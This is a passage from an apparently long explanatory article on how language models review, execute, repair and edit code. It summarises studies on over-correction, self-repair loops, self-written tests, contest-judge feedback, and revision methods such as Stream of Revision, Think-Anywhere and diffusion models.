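Asking for a fix made every model reject more correct code. Jin and Chen call this over-correction, and suggest that asking a model to justify and repair code leads it to assume something is wrong. The order of writing may also contribute. The longer prompt made the model answer yes or no before explaining, so the explanation could not change the verdict already written. The prompt that began with the requirements put the verdict last, and rejections fell in five of the six comparisons with the yes-or-no prompt, all except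 GPT-4o on MBPP. Since all the programs were correct, however, fewer rejections could mean either that the model judged better or that it answered yes more often.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) added a faulty version of each program and found that stricter prompts also had a benefit. On HumanEval, asking Claude 4.5 Sonnet for a fix as well as a yes-or-no answer cut its acceptance of faulty programs from 2.4% to 0.6%, but raised its rejection of correct ones from 26.2% to 36.0%. In terms of the formula, a stricter reviewer can raise both f and g, which helps only if many first drafts are wrong.

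Almost half of the models' explanations for 4,190 false rejections claimed a fault in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. Another 26% either misread a requirement or added one that the description did not contain. Misreadings can therefore damage a correct draft as well as produce a wrong one. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases. In 93% of these, it rejected the program and then wrote an explanation that supported it, as one might expect when the verdict comes first.

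Models can recognise that a program is faulty without identifying the cause. When they rejected a faulty HumanEval program, their explanations described the symptom correctly in at least 96% of cases but identified the type of bug in only 44% to 65%. A model that misidentifies the cause may then revise the wrong line.

These experiments probably overstate how often a reasoning model would abandon a good draft. The models were reviewing code in the user's message, and they are more inclined to find errors there than in their own text. The prompts also required a verdict before any written analysis, whereas in a reasoning trace the model can work through an example before deciding whether to change anything.

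Newer models do not consistently avoid the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs with the yes-or-no prompt, compared with 43.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier experiment. The two results are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4o's rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 26.2% between the two studies. Within the second study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 36.0% of the correct HumanEval programs in one set of results and 46.0% in another with the same kind of prompt. GPT-5.3 Codex did better than the other four models in Jaiswal and colleagues' experiment, where a misleading instruction lowered its score by 11 percentage points and theirs by 16 to 30. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

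Jin and Chen reduced over-correction much further by running both the original program and the proposed fix and comparing the results. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while the share of faulty programs it accepted rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%. But the procedure used the benchmark's own tests, which a model normally does not have while drafting.

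## What running the code adds to rereading it

When a model rereads a draft, it has only the request, the text it has written and what it learned in training. Rereading can reveal a consequence the model missed, but a false belief that caused a bug can also make the bug look right. Running the draft adds outside information, because a Python interpreter behaves the same way whatever the model believes about Python.

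If a draft calls `DataFrame.append`, which pandas has removed, Python stops at that line with the error `'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'append'`. This is direct evidence against the model's assumption that the method exists.

Running a program doesn't show whether what it does is correct, though. With its import and parameter in place, `top_words` would run without an error but still count "end" and "end." as different words. Only a user's test or a contest judge can show that the model misread the request.

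### Running a program by hand

A model without an interpreter can still work through its code line by line, and reasoning models are fairly good at this. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, gave four of them 427 correct Python programs and asked what each would output. Every program came with five ordinary inputs, five edge cases (such as an empty string or the largest allowed number) and two invalid inputs that the model should reject. Accuracy ranged from about 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input. The paper's counts give these error rates for the valid inputs:

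| | Ordinary inputs | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.2% | 12.3% |

Edge cases are often the inputs most worth checking, and the models were less reliable on them. Small error rates also add up over several checks. If a model works through a correct draft on five inputs, with an independent 5% chance of a slip on each, it will get at least one wrong result 23% of the time and may then change code that was already right.

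The researchers sorted about 1,400 failures on valid inputs into nine types.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 48% | Works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 9% | Reads `range(-11, 0, -1)` as eleven numbers, though it is empty |
| Misreporting the result | 8% | Reaches "aaayyyaba" but reports "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipping statements | 8% | Leaves out updates inside a loop |
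| Not verifying a step | 7% | Stops at 2639 without checking whether it is prime |
| Misreading the input | 7% | Gets the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 6% | Takes a false condition to be true |
| Built-in functions | 4% | Gives the wrong MD5 hash |
| Invented results | 2% | Makes up large numbers instead of computing them |

An interpreter would have avoided all of these errors. For 439 of the computation errors, Abdollahi and colleagues ran only the expression that the model had got wrong, then gave the model the correct value and the correct part of its trace and let it continue. This fixed 258 cases. In the others, the model sometimes failed to use the value or made a new mistake later. The researchers had also found each faulty step by hand. A model working alone would not have that help, but running the whole program makes the search unnecessary.

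### Write, run, read, rewrite

In self-repair, the model writes a program, software runs it against tests, and the model reads any error message and writes a new version. The loop repeats until the program passes or the attempts run out.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* allowed up to four repairs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval and on a 257-problem version of MBPP. The middle column shows how many of the initially failing HumanEval programs the model eventually repaired.

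| | HumanEval, first try | One repair | Four repairs | Failures repaired | MBPP, first try | Four repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 30% | 55.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 61% | 67.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 58% | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 52% | 72.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.7 | 40% | 70.8 | 88.3 |
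| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 73% | 63.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 64% | 66.5 | 92.2 |

Every model improved on both sets, but not all of the improvement came from debugging. The error messages came from the same tests that decided success, so a failed test could reveal details of the task that the description had left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first score on HumanEval was low partly because the software sometimes failed to separate the model's code from its reasoning, so some of its 17-point gain may come from better formatting.

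A model's ability to repair an error depends on what the error message contains. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but returns the wrong result. A name error identifies the cause. For the first draft of `top_words`, Python would report that `Counter` is not defined and, after the model had imported it, that `ignored` is not defined. A failed assertion shows only that the result is wrong, so the model has to work out why. These harder-to-repair errors were also the most common on the first try for all seven models.

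*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) found the same order of difficulty on 32 LeetCode problems that four models had often failed. Its feedback for a wrong answer was more detailed, with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output, yet logic errors were still much harder to repair than syntax and runtime errors. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving for up to ten rounds and benefited far more from the feedback than the two models without a reasoning phase.

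Reasoning seems to help a model use an error message, even when the model reasons only because the prompt asks it to. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, two rounds of repair raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 6.7 points, and by 12.2 when the prompt asked it to work out the cause of the error before fixing the code. For Qwen3 32B, with its thinking mode off, the same change to the prompt increased the gain from 3.7 to 7.3 points. The size of the effect is uncertain because Llama's first-try score varied by three points between runs with the same initial prompt.

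All seven models failed on a few problems, including HumanEval/132 and HumanEval/145. HumanEval/145 involves sorting a list of integers by the sum of their digits, but the description doesn't explain how to treat a minus sign. Its one example with negative numbers works only if the sign belongs to the first digit, so that −12 counts as −1 + 2 = 1. A message that the order is wrong doesn't reveal this rule, so a model that has assumed a different one can rewrite the sorting code many times without finding it.

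### Repair or a fresh attempt

A second attempt might have succeeded without any feedback, so a fair test compares repair with fresh attempts, generating the same total number of programs each way. Olausson and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-4 on APPS, a set of interview and contest problems. Ten first programs with one repair each solved 5% more problems, in relative terms, than 20 fresh programs. Two first programs with ten repairs each solved 3% fewer than 22 fresh ones. GPT-4 was weak at diagnosing the bugs. When human programmers explained them instead, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

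In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) let models write three programs per contest problem and submit one. GPT-4o solved 27.6% of the problems when it wrote the programs independently, 23.1% when it wrote them one after another with feedback from the public tests, and 31.5% when prompts also made it reason. Llama 3.1 405B solved 32.9%, 35.4% and 40.1% in the same conditions. They also found that more detailed feedback led models to make smaller edits, which helps with a simple bug but keeps a model close to a bad approach.

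Newer models do better at repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* compared up to five attempts with feedback against five independent programs on HumanEval:

| | With feedback | Independent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The largest of these differences is about six problems. The two conditions also used different sampling settings, which could account for part of it.

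The paper also concludes that repair uses fewer tokens, since Llama 3.3 70B used 112,000 with feedback and 231,000 for independent programs. But the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the other method appears to have generated all five programs for every problem. If independent attempts had also stopped at the first success, and the first attempt had succeeded as often as in the repair loop, only 28 problems would have needed more programs, at most four each. The total would have been at most 276 programs instead of 820, or about 78,000 tokens, which is fewer than repair used.

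*Try Again, Don't Look Back* stopped both methods at the first success, and fresh attempts used the fewest tokens at all three model sizes. Small models had lower pass rates when they saw a failed program, perhaps because they often repeated it. They returned a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries with the old one in view, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Adding the test output made no measurable difference compared with only telling the model that its program was wrong. Seeing the failed program with that notice lowered the pass rate by 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the problems at first, but by 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. This may be because a stronger model's failed program is usually close to right, so staying near it does little harm.

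Repairing code often worked less well than generating a fresh attempt in 2023, but the two now perform about equally on easy benchmarks. Repair has the clearest advantage when the model reasons about the feedback before rewriting the code.

### A slow program that checks a fast one

A model that can run code does not always have tests to run it against. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* shows how o3 dealt with this on a contest problem about strings. It wrote a slow solution that was simple enough to trust, generated random strings of up to four letters, and compared the slow program's answers with those of its fast one. For the shortest-stretch task from earlier, the slow program could look like this:

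```python
def slow_stretch(nums, K):
    best = None
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums) + 1):
            if sum(nums[i:j]) >= K and (best is None or j - i < best):
                best = j - i
    return best
```

The brute-force program tries every stretch of the list, which would take far too long on 100,000 numbers but is instant on four. It follows the wording of the task almost line by line and leaves little room for a mistake in the method.

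Very small inputs can expose the faulty sliding window. With K = 3 and integers from −5 to 5, the window fails on 12 of the 121 possible two-number lists. On [−2, 4], for example, it returns `None`, although the 4 alone reaches K. The chance that a hundred random lists of this size would all miss the flaw is about 3 in 100,000. With random tests, the model does not have to think of a revealing case, which was a matter of luck in the earlier example.

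The check works because the two programs use different methods, so a flaw in the fast method is unlikely to appear in the slow one. But the same model wrote both from the same reading of the request. If it read "at least K" as "more than K", both programs would use `>` and agree on every input. Running the slow program on the examples in a contest statement can catch some of these misreadings, because the problem's author wrote the examples. Small random inputs also can't test whether the fast program is fast enough.

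OpenAI reports that o3 often used this strategy when solutions were hard to verify, but does not measure how much it improved the results or how often both programs were based on the same misreading of the problem.

### When the model writes the tests

Models can also write ordinary tests, each with an input and an expected output. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests per problem and then repair any program that failed one. At least 90% of the test inputs were valid, but only 77% to 90% of the expected outputs were right. Depending on the model and benchmark, 44% to 59% of the test suites had all their expected outputs right.

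When GPT-4o wrote tests for HumanEval problems, 89.8% of its expected outputs were correct. If the errors were spread at random, only about 34% of its test suites would have none, but 59% had none. The errors therefore cluster on certain problems, as they would if the model had misunderstood those problems.

A wrong test does the most damage when the program is already correct. The task in HumanEval/135 is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o wrote a correct program, then wrote a test with an expected output of 1 when the right answer was 4. When the program failed this test, the model changed its correct interpretation of the condition to fit the test.

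Such cases were common enough to lower the scores. The table shows pass rates on HumanEval+ after one round of repair with different kinds of feedback. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests.

| | No repair | Benchmark's tests | Model's own tests | Values during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 90.2% | 84.1% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 92.1% | 81.1% | 89.6% |
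| Llama-3-70B | 73.8% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 83.5% | 76.2% | 82.3% |

The loss occurred because most of the first programs were already right. GPT-4o's first programs failed HumanEval's original tests on 13 of the 164 problems, but 67 of the test suites it wrote contained a wrong expected output. Even if all 13 wrong programs were tested with faulty suites, the other 54 faulty suites were used on correct programs. A failed test was therefore much more likely to be a false alarm than a sign of a real bug.

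GPT-4o initially solved only 46.0% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, so more of the failed tests reflected real bugs. Its score rose to 49.3% when it learned only that its program had failed, but to just 46.4% when it also saw the details of the failed test, including the expected output, which could be wrong. The other three models scored lower after a round of repair with either kind of feedback.

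The last column of the table shows a way to run code without relying on an expected output. The model is given the program's variable values at each stage and judges whether they fit the task. On HumanEval/135, this led GPT-4o to keep its correct program. The gains were small, at most 1.3 points on LiveCodeBench after one round, and Llama-3-70B's score still fell on HumanEval+. But the interpreter reports only what happened when the code ran, so a wrong guess about the output can't be mistaken for evidence.

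### Five rounds of feedback from a contest judge

A contest judge gives reliable but very limited feedback. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and learn the score for each subtask, a version of the problem with its own limits on the input. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes GenCorrect, a repair loop that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA built around these scores.

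In each round, the model writes up to 200 candidate programs. The software discards those that don't compile, groups the rest by similarity and submits one program from each of ten groups. It records the best score so far on every subtask. In the next round, the model receives these scores and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve solved subtasks, work on the remaining gaps and keep some variety. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions.

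The table shows scores out of 600 on IOI 2025 for a model with 30 billion parameters (Nano-CC) and one with 550 billion (Ultra-CC). A gold medal required 438.3 points. The last column counts the best score on each subtask among 200 independent programs, as if the contest had allowed the model to submit them all.

| | After round one | After round five | 200 independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|
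| Nano-CC | 360.6 | 468.2 | 461 |
| Ultra-CC | 343.9 | 502.0 | 505 |

Feedback may not account for all of the 108 points the smaller model gained or the 158 the larger one gained. The later rounds also added 40 submissions and up to 800 new programs, and either could have raised the score. The last column shows that 200 programs written without feedback already contained solutions worth about as much as the final scores. In the first round, the software could submit only ten programs and must have left many good ones unsubmitted.

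These figures show that GenCorrect can get about the same score from 50 submissions as from 200, which is valuable in a contest that limits submissions. They don't show that feedback let the models solve subtasks that independent attempts couldn't. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers could have the model write 1,000 independent programs, submit 50 of them in five batches of ten, and hide the scores from the model.

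Progress stopped sooner on the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the judge reports only whether a program solved the whole problem. Nano-CC rose from 8.6 to 9.4 problems solved out of 12 and levelled off after the third round. Ultra-CC rose from 9.0 to 9.6 in two rounds and stayed there. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail verdict gives the model too little information to guide its revisions. The remaining problems may also have been too hard, and without partial credit, progress on them would not show in the score.

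The team then ran an adapted version of Ultra-CC during IOI 2026, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. For this run, the researchers had retrained the model on solutions from a stronger teacher and expanded the last round to 1,000 candidates. The software ranked these candidates by running them on inputs from generators that the model had written. In five runs after the contest, the standard five-round version averaged 521.7 and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, a range that includes the live result.

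## Generators that can edit what they have already written

Running the code can show a reasoning model that its draft is wrong, but the model still has to rewrite the faulty part. Several research groups have tried to let models edit what they have already written. Their methods differ mostly in how far back a model can edit.

### Patches inside the token stream

Yang and colleagues, who described the append-only constraint, also proposed a way around it called Stream of Revision. They gave a model a few extra tokens that work as editing commands. In the middle of a program, the model can produce a trigger token, copy the faulty piece of its code between two markers, and write a replacement between two more. A separate program, the renderer, finds the latest occurrence of the copied piece and swaps in the replacement. It also hides the commands from the user. To correct the signature of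 `top_words`, the model would copy the first of these lines and write the second:

```python
def top_words(text, k):
def top_words(text, k, ignored):
```

This takes perhaps 30 tokens, however long the function is. The model could add the missing import the same way, by replacing the first line with an import followed by that line. While the model copies the code to be replaced, the software permits only tokens that match code already in the program. In 36 of 355 edits made without this rule, the model tried to replace code that didn't exist.

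Even when the model edits a line, it only appends tokens. The old line stays in its context, followed by the correction, much as an abandoned draft stays in a reasoning trace. The correction replaces the old line only in the rendered program.

Yang and colleagues took training data from public records of security vulnerabilities. They kept 1,022 fixes to C or C++ code that each changed one place in one function, and mixed them with ordinary programming examples. They then tested three models on CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark whose prompts tend to elicit insecure code. Its software scans each program for known insecure patterns. The table gives the share of programs that passed the scan, and pass@1 on C and C++ versions of HumanEval.

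| | Secure C, before | after | Secure C++, before | after | HumanEval, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.4% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.4% | 75.3% | 76.5% | 84.3% | 57.3% | 59.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 70.4% | 77.2% | 78.9% | 86.4% | 29.2% | 30.9% |

Most of the security gain seems to come from the edits. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the corrected functions alone, it reached only 66.5% in C and 78.2% in C++. However, on the same model, SafeCoder, an earlier method that trains a model to write secure code the first time, matched Stream of Revision in C and came within a point of it in C++.

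The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made an edit in 19% of the security tasks but only once in all of HumanEval, so its four-point gain on HumanEval must come from the training rather than from editing. Whether a model can use these commands to repair faulty logic is therefore still untested. Even in the security tasks, about a third of the 40 revised programs the researchers inspected contained edits that only tidied the code.

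The edits added about 7% to the length of the output. Only four of 322 revised programs stopped parsing, though a program can parse and still do the wrong thing. Results were uneven in languages outside the training data. For example, CodeLlama's share of secure Java programs fell from 76.1% to 72.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Editing no longer saves tokens when a mistake affects the whole program. If `top_words` had to count only the last hour of a live stream, the model would need to copy and replace nearly every line, which takes more tokens than rewriting the function.

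### Thinking in the middle of a line

Some mistakes become visible only once the model is writing the code. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, let a model pause at any token of its answer, write a block of reasoning and then carry on. If s is the usual reasoning before the answer, c₁, c₂, … are pieces of code and h₁, h₂, … are the blocks between them, the model writes

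s, c₁, h₁, c₂, h₂, …, c₍M+1₎

and the software removes s and every h, then joins the pieces of code to make the program.

This lets the model think at the difficult point but not change what it has already written. Just before writing `ignored` in the fourth line of `top_words`, the model could stop and notice that the function has no such parameter. It could then avoid using the undefined name, but the first line would still lack the parameter the user wanted.

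Models rarely pause in this way, even when a prompt tells them to. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 5,000 examples, and kept them whether or not the code was correct. They then used reinforcement learning on 14,000 programming problems. Passing the tests earned 90% of the reward, and the rest depended on using the format, including at least one pause inside the code.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The model's average score over LeetCode, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MBPP was 61.0% before training, 68.4% after reinforcement learning with reasoning only before the code, and 70.3% with Think-Anywhere. The advantage over ordinary reasoning is small, about five problems on HumanEval, where it was largest.

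The Gemini examples may account for some of Think-Anywhere's advantage over the comparison model, which apparently didn't train on them. Think-Anywhere scored 69.4% on LeetCode with the examples but 63.4% without them, below the comparison model's 67.3%. When the researchers replaced the contents of the blocks with meaningless padding tokens, the score fell to 67.6%, so the written reasoning does seem to help.

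Think-Anywhere used fewer tokens overall because the reasoning before the code became much shorter. The model tended to pause where the next few tokens were uncertain, most often in assignments and return statements. The pauses were also partly habitual, since many came straight after an equals sign.

### Redrawing the latest tokens

Resample-Previous-Tokens does change earlier text, but only just behind the point of writing. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, start from the observation that a token is easier to predict when the token after it is also known. Once the model has written xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, it redraws the first in view of the second, then the second in view of the new first:

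xᵢ ~ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₊₁)

xᵢ₊₁ ~ p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

An ordinary model has never learned to predict a token from the text on both sides. To teach this, Gat and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that had trained on 900 billion tokens, and changed its training for the remaining 100 billion. In half of the remaining sequences, they moved about 2% of the tokens slightly later, so that the model had to predict each moved token after seeing the text that surrounds its original position. The comparison model finished its training normally on the same data.

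Gat and colleagues report a relative gain of about 10% on coding and reasoning tests. On the eight coding tests, the average score rises from 27.5% to 29.6% at the best setting, a relative gain of nearly 8%. The specially trained model averaged 29.1% when it wrote normally, without redrawing any tokens, so about three quarters of the gain on code came from the new training and a quarter from redrawing tokens.

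Individual results are noisy. In C#, for example, the comparison model's score fell from 22.8% to 17.7% during the last tenth of its ordinary training. More redrawing didn't help, since the average was only 28.7% after two full rounds. Widening the window from two tokens to three brought no practical benefit. The method can change a variable name that fits badly with the bracket after it, but it can't reach a signature several lines back.

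### Filling in masks

Diffusion language models drop the left-to-right order. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind, which uses masks. Generation begins with a row of mask tokens, each marking an empty position. The network predicts a token for every mask, the software keeps a few of the predictions, and the process repeats until no masks remain. The network uses the text on both sides of each gap, so it could write the loop in `top_words` first and the parameter list afterwards.

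To train such a model, developers take a finished text x, choose a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, and hide each token with probability t. Calling the result z_t, training maximises the average of

(1/t) · log p(x | z_t)

where the logarithm adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. Dividing by t keeps heavily masked texts from dominating the average just because they have more tokens to predict.

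This plain form can fill positions in any order, but it never revises a token once it has been filled in. In training, every visible token is correct, and the model learns only to fill gaps. Filling several positions at once also produces a new kind of mistake, because two tokens chosen in the same step may not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been fine.

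Remasking turns some written tokens back into masks, so the model can fill them again with more of the text in view. Kuleshov and colleagues report an experiment on ordinary text in which plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing. With remasking, it scored 0.40 after 1,024 steps and 0.66 after 4,096. An autoregressive model scored 0.76.

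Another type of diffusion uses no masks and instead starts from random tokens, which it replaces step by step. Any position can change at any step. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google with 26 billion parameters, works this way. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* explains that when the model's confidence in a token drops, the software can put noise back in that position and replace the token.

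However, DiffusionGemma writes long texts in blocks of 256 tokens, and it stores and reuses its computation for each finished block. It can revise tokens in the block it is currently writing, but not in earlier blocks. In a 400-token program, the signature would already be fixed when the model wrote the last 144 tokens.

Two diffusion models were adapted from autoregressive ones, which allows fairly direct comparisons. Google built DiffusionGemma by continuing the training of the autoregressive Gemma 4, and NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* lists scores for both. In *Dream-Coder 7B*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5-Coder-7B into a masked diffusion model.

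| Models | Test | Diffusion | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 | LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.1% | 77.1% |
| | Codeforces rating | 1429 | 1718 |
| Dream-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | HumanEval | 82.9% | 88.4% |
| | MBPP | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| | BigCodeBench | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| | LiveCodeBench, October 2024 to May 2025 | 21.4% | 19.3% |

The diffusion models score lower on every test but one. Being able to write in any order does affect how they work, since Dream-Coder sometimes outlined a complex program before filling in the details. We can't tell from the scores how much revision contributes, because the models in each pair also differ in their later training. A better test would be to run DiffusionGemma without letting it replace tokens it has already written.

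Speed is the main reason to use these models today. DataNorth's *Google releases DiffusionGemma 26B-A4B* cites Google's figure of more than 1,000 tokens per second on one H100 AI chip. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a faster model could write a longer chain of reasoning in the same time. Diffusion may therefore speed up drafting as well as offer an alternative to it.

### What erasing adds in theory

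In *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked which of these freedoms lets a model solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. Writing in any order adds little by itself. They prove that a left-to-right model can imitate an any-order model by writing each token together with its position. This lengthens the text only by a constant factor, and attention can put the tokens in order. The proof assumes that both models use the same kind of network and write one token per step. Writing many tokens per step does save time on problems that split into parallel parts.

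If a model of either kind can never erase what it has written, everything it works out permanently takes up space in its context. With a context of S tokens, it can't solve a problem that needs more than about S³ steps of ordinary serial computation, ignoring logarithmic factors, so longer computations need longer contexts.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues remove this limit with three operations. At every step, the network can turn any token back into a mask, insert a new mask after any position, and delete any existing mask. Replacing a token takes two steps, one to mask it and one to fill the mask. To add a parameter to `top_words`, the network inserts masks after `k` and fills them, and the rest of the function shifts to make room.

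With these operations, the context only needs to be about as large as the computation's working memory, however long the computation runs. If the context grows polynomially with the size of the problem, a model that can't erase can solve only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A model that can erase can solve any problem that needs only polynomial memory, a class known as PSPACE, which includes many problems with no known fast solution. Erasing saves memory but not time, so a hard search may still take exponentially many steps.

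An editing model can generate exactly the matched strings of brackets by repeatedly inserting a bracket and its partner together at any position, because each insertion leaves the string matched. A left-to-right model may stop only when everything so far is matched, so it has to check this at each step. Yang, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with at least two types of bracket, no fixed-depth transformer can do this check for strings of every length. Their proof assumes that constant-depth circuits are weaker than logarithmic-depth ones, which nobody has proved.

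They present this as an example from coding, but the theorem covers "two-sided" brackets, where a closing bracket may also come before its partner, so `)(` counts as matched. Programming languages don't allow this, and their brackets are easier to check. The theorem also concerns a model that writes the string directly, whereas a reasoning model can first work out the balance in its trace. The earlier theorems on chain of thought explain why such steps help.

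A left-to-right model can imitate an editing model by listing its edits, each with an operation, a position and a token. After many insertions and deletions, the model has to replay the whole list to find out which token is now at position 10. A further result, which rests on another unproved assumption, is that a transformer of fixed depth can't always do this in one pass. The model can avoid the problem by writing out the current state from time to time. Yang, Zhou and colleagues consider this too contrived for practical training, but a reasoning model does much the same when it writes a fresh draft. Stream of Revision keeps only the original text and the patches in its context, so it could have this difficulty in a long program with many edits, though its outputs in the security tests averaged just 220 tokens.

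### How far the puzzles carry over

In Sudoku, a solver often has to guess, follow the consequences and take the guess back. Yang, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to do this with remasking and compared its results with those from an earlier study.

| | Parameters | Training puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no order taught | 42 million | 1.8 million | 9.73% |
| Autoregressive, order taught | 42 million | 1.8 million | 87.18% |
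| Any order, simplest version | 6 million | 1.8 million | 6.88% |
| Any order, best rule for choosing cells | 6 million | 1.8 million | 89.49% |
| With remasking | 1.2 million | 100 | 99.28% |

The model trained on only 100 puzzles, but they provided about 2.5 million worked steps. A conventional solving program worked through each puzzle, and the researchers recorded every entry, guess and retreat, about 25,000 steps per puzzle. The models in the earlier study were not trained on these steps, so the new model's lead reflects both its ability to erase and its more detailed training data.

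The table also shows how much a good order matters. Teaching the autoregressive model an order raised its score from 10% to 87%, close to that of the best any-order model. This fits the proof that any-order writing adds little by itself.

The editing model uses less memory because it keeps the whole puzzle in 324 tokens and can take thousands of steps without needing more. A model that can only append would need at least 25,000 tokens to record a search of 25,000 steps.

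A second experiment trained both kinds of model on the same 100,000 examples. The task was to cut as few links as possible in a network so that no path led from one chosen node to another. The editing model's accuracy stayed above 99.9% for networks of up to ten nodes. The autoregressive model, which had to write every edit as a position, an operation and a value, fell from 90% with four nodes to 43% with five and 0.3% with six. This comparison is fairer, but it uses the format that the theory predicts will be hard for an autoregressive model. The researchers didn't test an autoregressive model that rewrote the whole network after each round of changes, which would be closer to drafting.

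These results support the narrow claim that a search that backtracks thousands of times wastes most of a large reasoning model's context if the model can only append, and that erasing avoids this. Most coding tasks need only a handful of drafts, which usually fit in the context window, so erasing should matter more for large programs and long searches. Code also has no equivalent of the Sudoku solver, which has every rule built in and can supply the right next step after any wrong guess. Tests can show that a program fails, but the model must usually find the correction itself.

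### Editing compared with drafting

The table compares drafting with methods that remove or loosen the left-to-right constraint. The last column gives the largest model described in the sources for each method.

| | What the model can change | Extra cost | Training | Visible record | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting in a trace | Everything, by writing it again | Often thousands of tokens | Problems with automatic tests | The full trace, if the developer shows it | Leading commercial models |
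| Stream of Revision | Any passage it can copy | About 7% more output | 1,022 security fixes, plus ordinary code | Old and new text side by side | 7 billion parameters |
| Think-Anywhere | Nothing already written | Fewer tokens than reasoning first | 5,000 examples and 14,000 problems | Reasoning next to the code | 8 billion |
| Resample-Previous-Tokens | The last two tokens | More passes through the network | 100 billion tokens of text | None | 8 billion |
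| Diffusion with remasking or random tokens | The current block | Extra steps for refinement | Large-scale training, often from an autoregressive model | A series of half-finished texts | 100 billion |
| Remasking, inserting and deleting | Everything | Many steps in a small context | Step-by-step records from a solver | Every state of the puzzle | 1.2 million (Sudoku) |

Stream of Revision seems the most efficient and readable approach when a mistake is local. A patch takes a few dozen tokens, and a reviewer can see exactly which line the model replaced. A diffusion model may change hundreds of tokens over many steps, with no explanation of what was wrong. A reasoning trace often includes the reason for a change, but the reader has to find it among thousands of tokens.

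Training data is easier to get for drafting than for editing. Reinforcement learning needs only problems and tests, and the model finds its own ways to revise. The editing methods need examples of edits or a new form of training. Public version histories contain many edits, but they mostly record changes between finished versions, while a model needs to learn to catch mistakes in a half-written function. More edits don't always help, either. When Yang and colleagues enlarged their set of security fixes roughly ninefold with less carefully chosen examples, security hardly improved and the model made more unnecessary changes.

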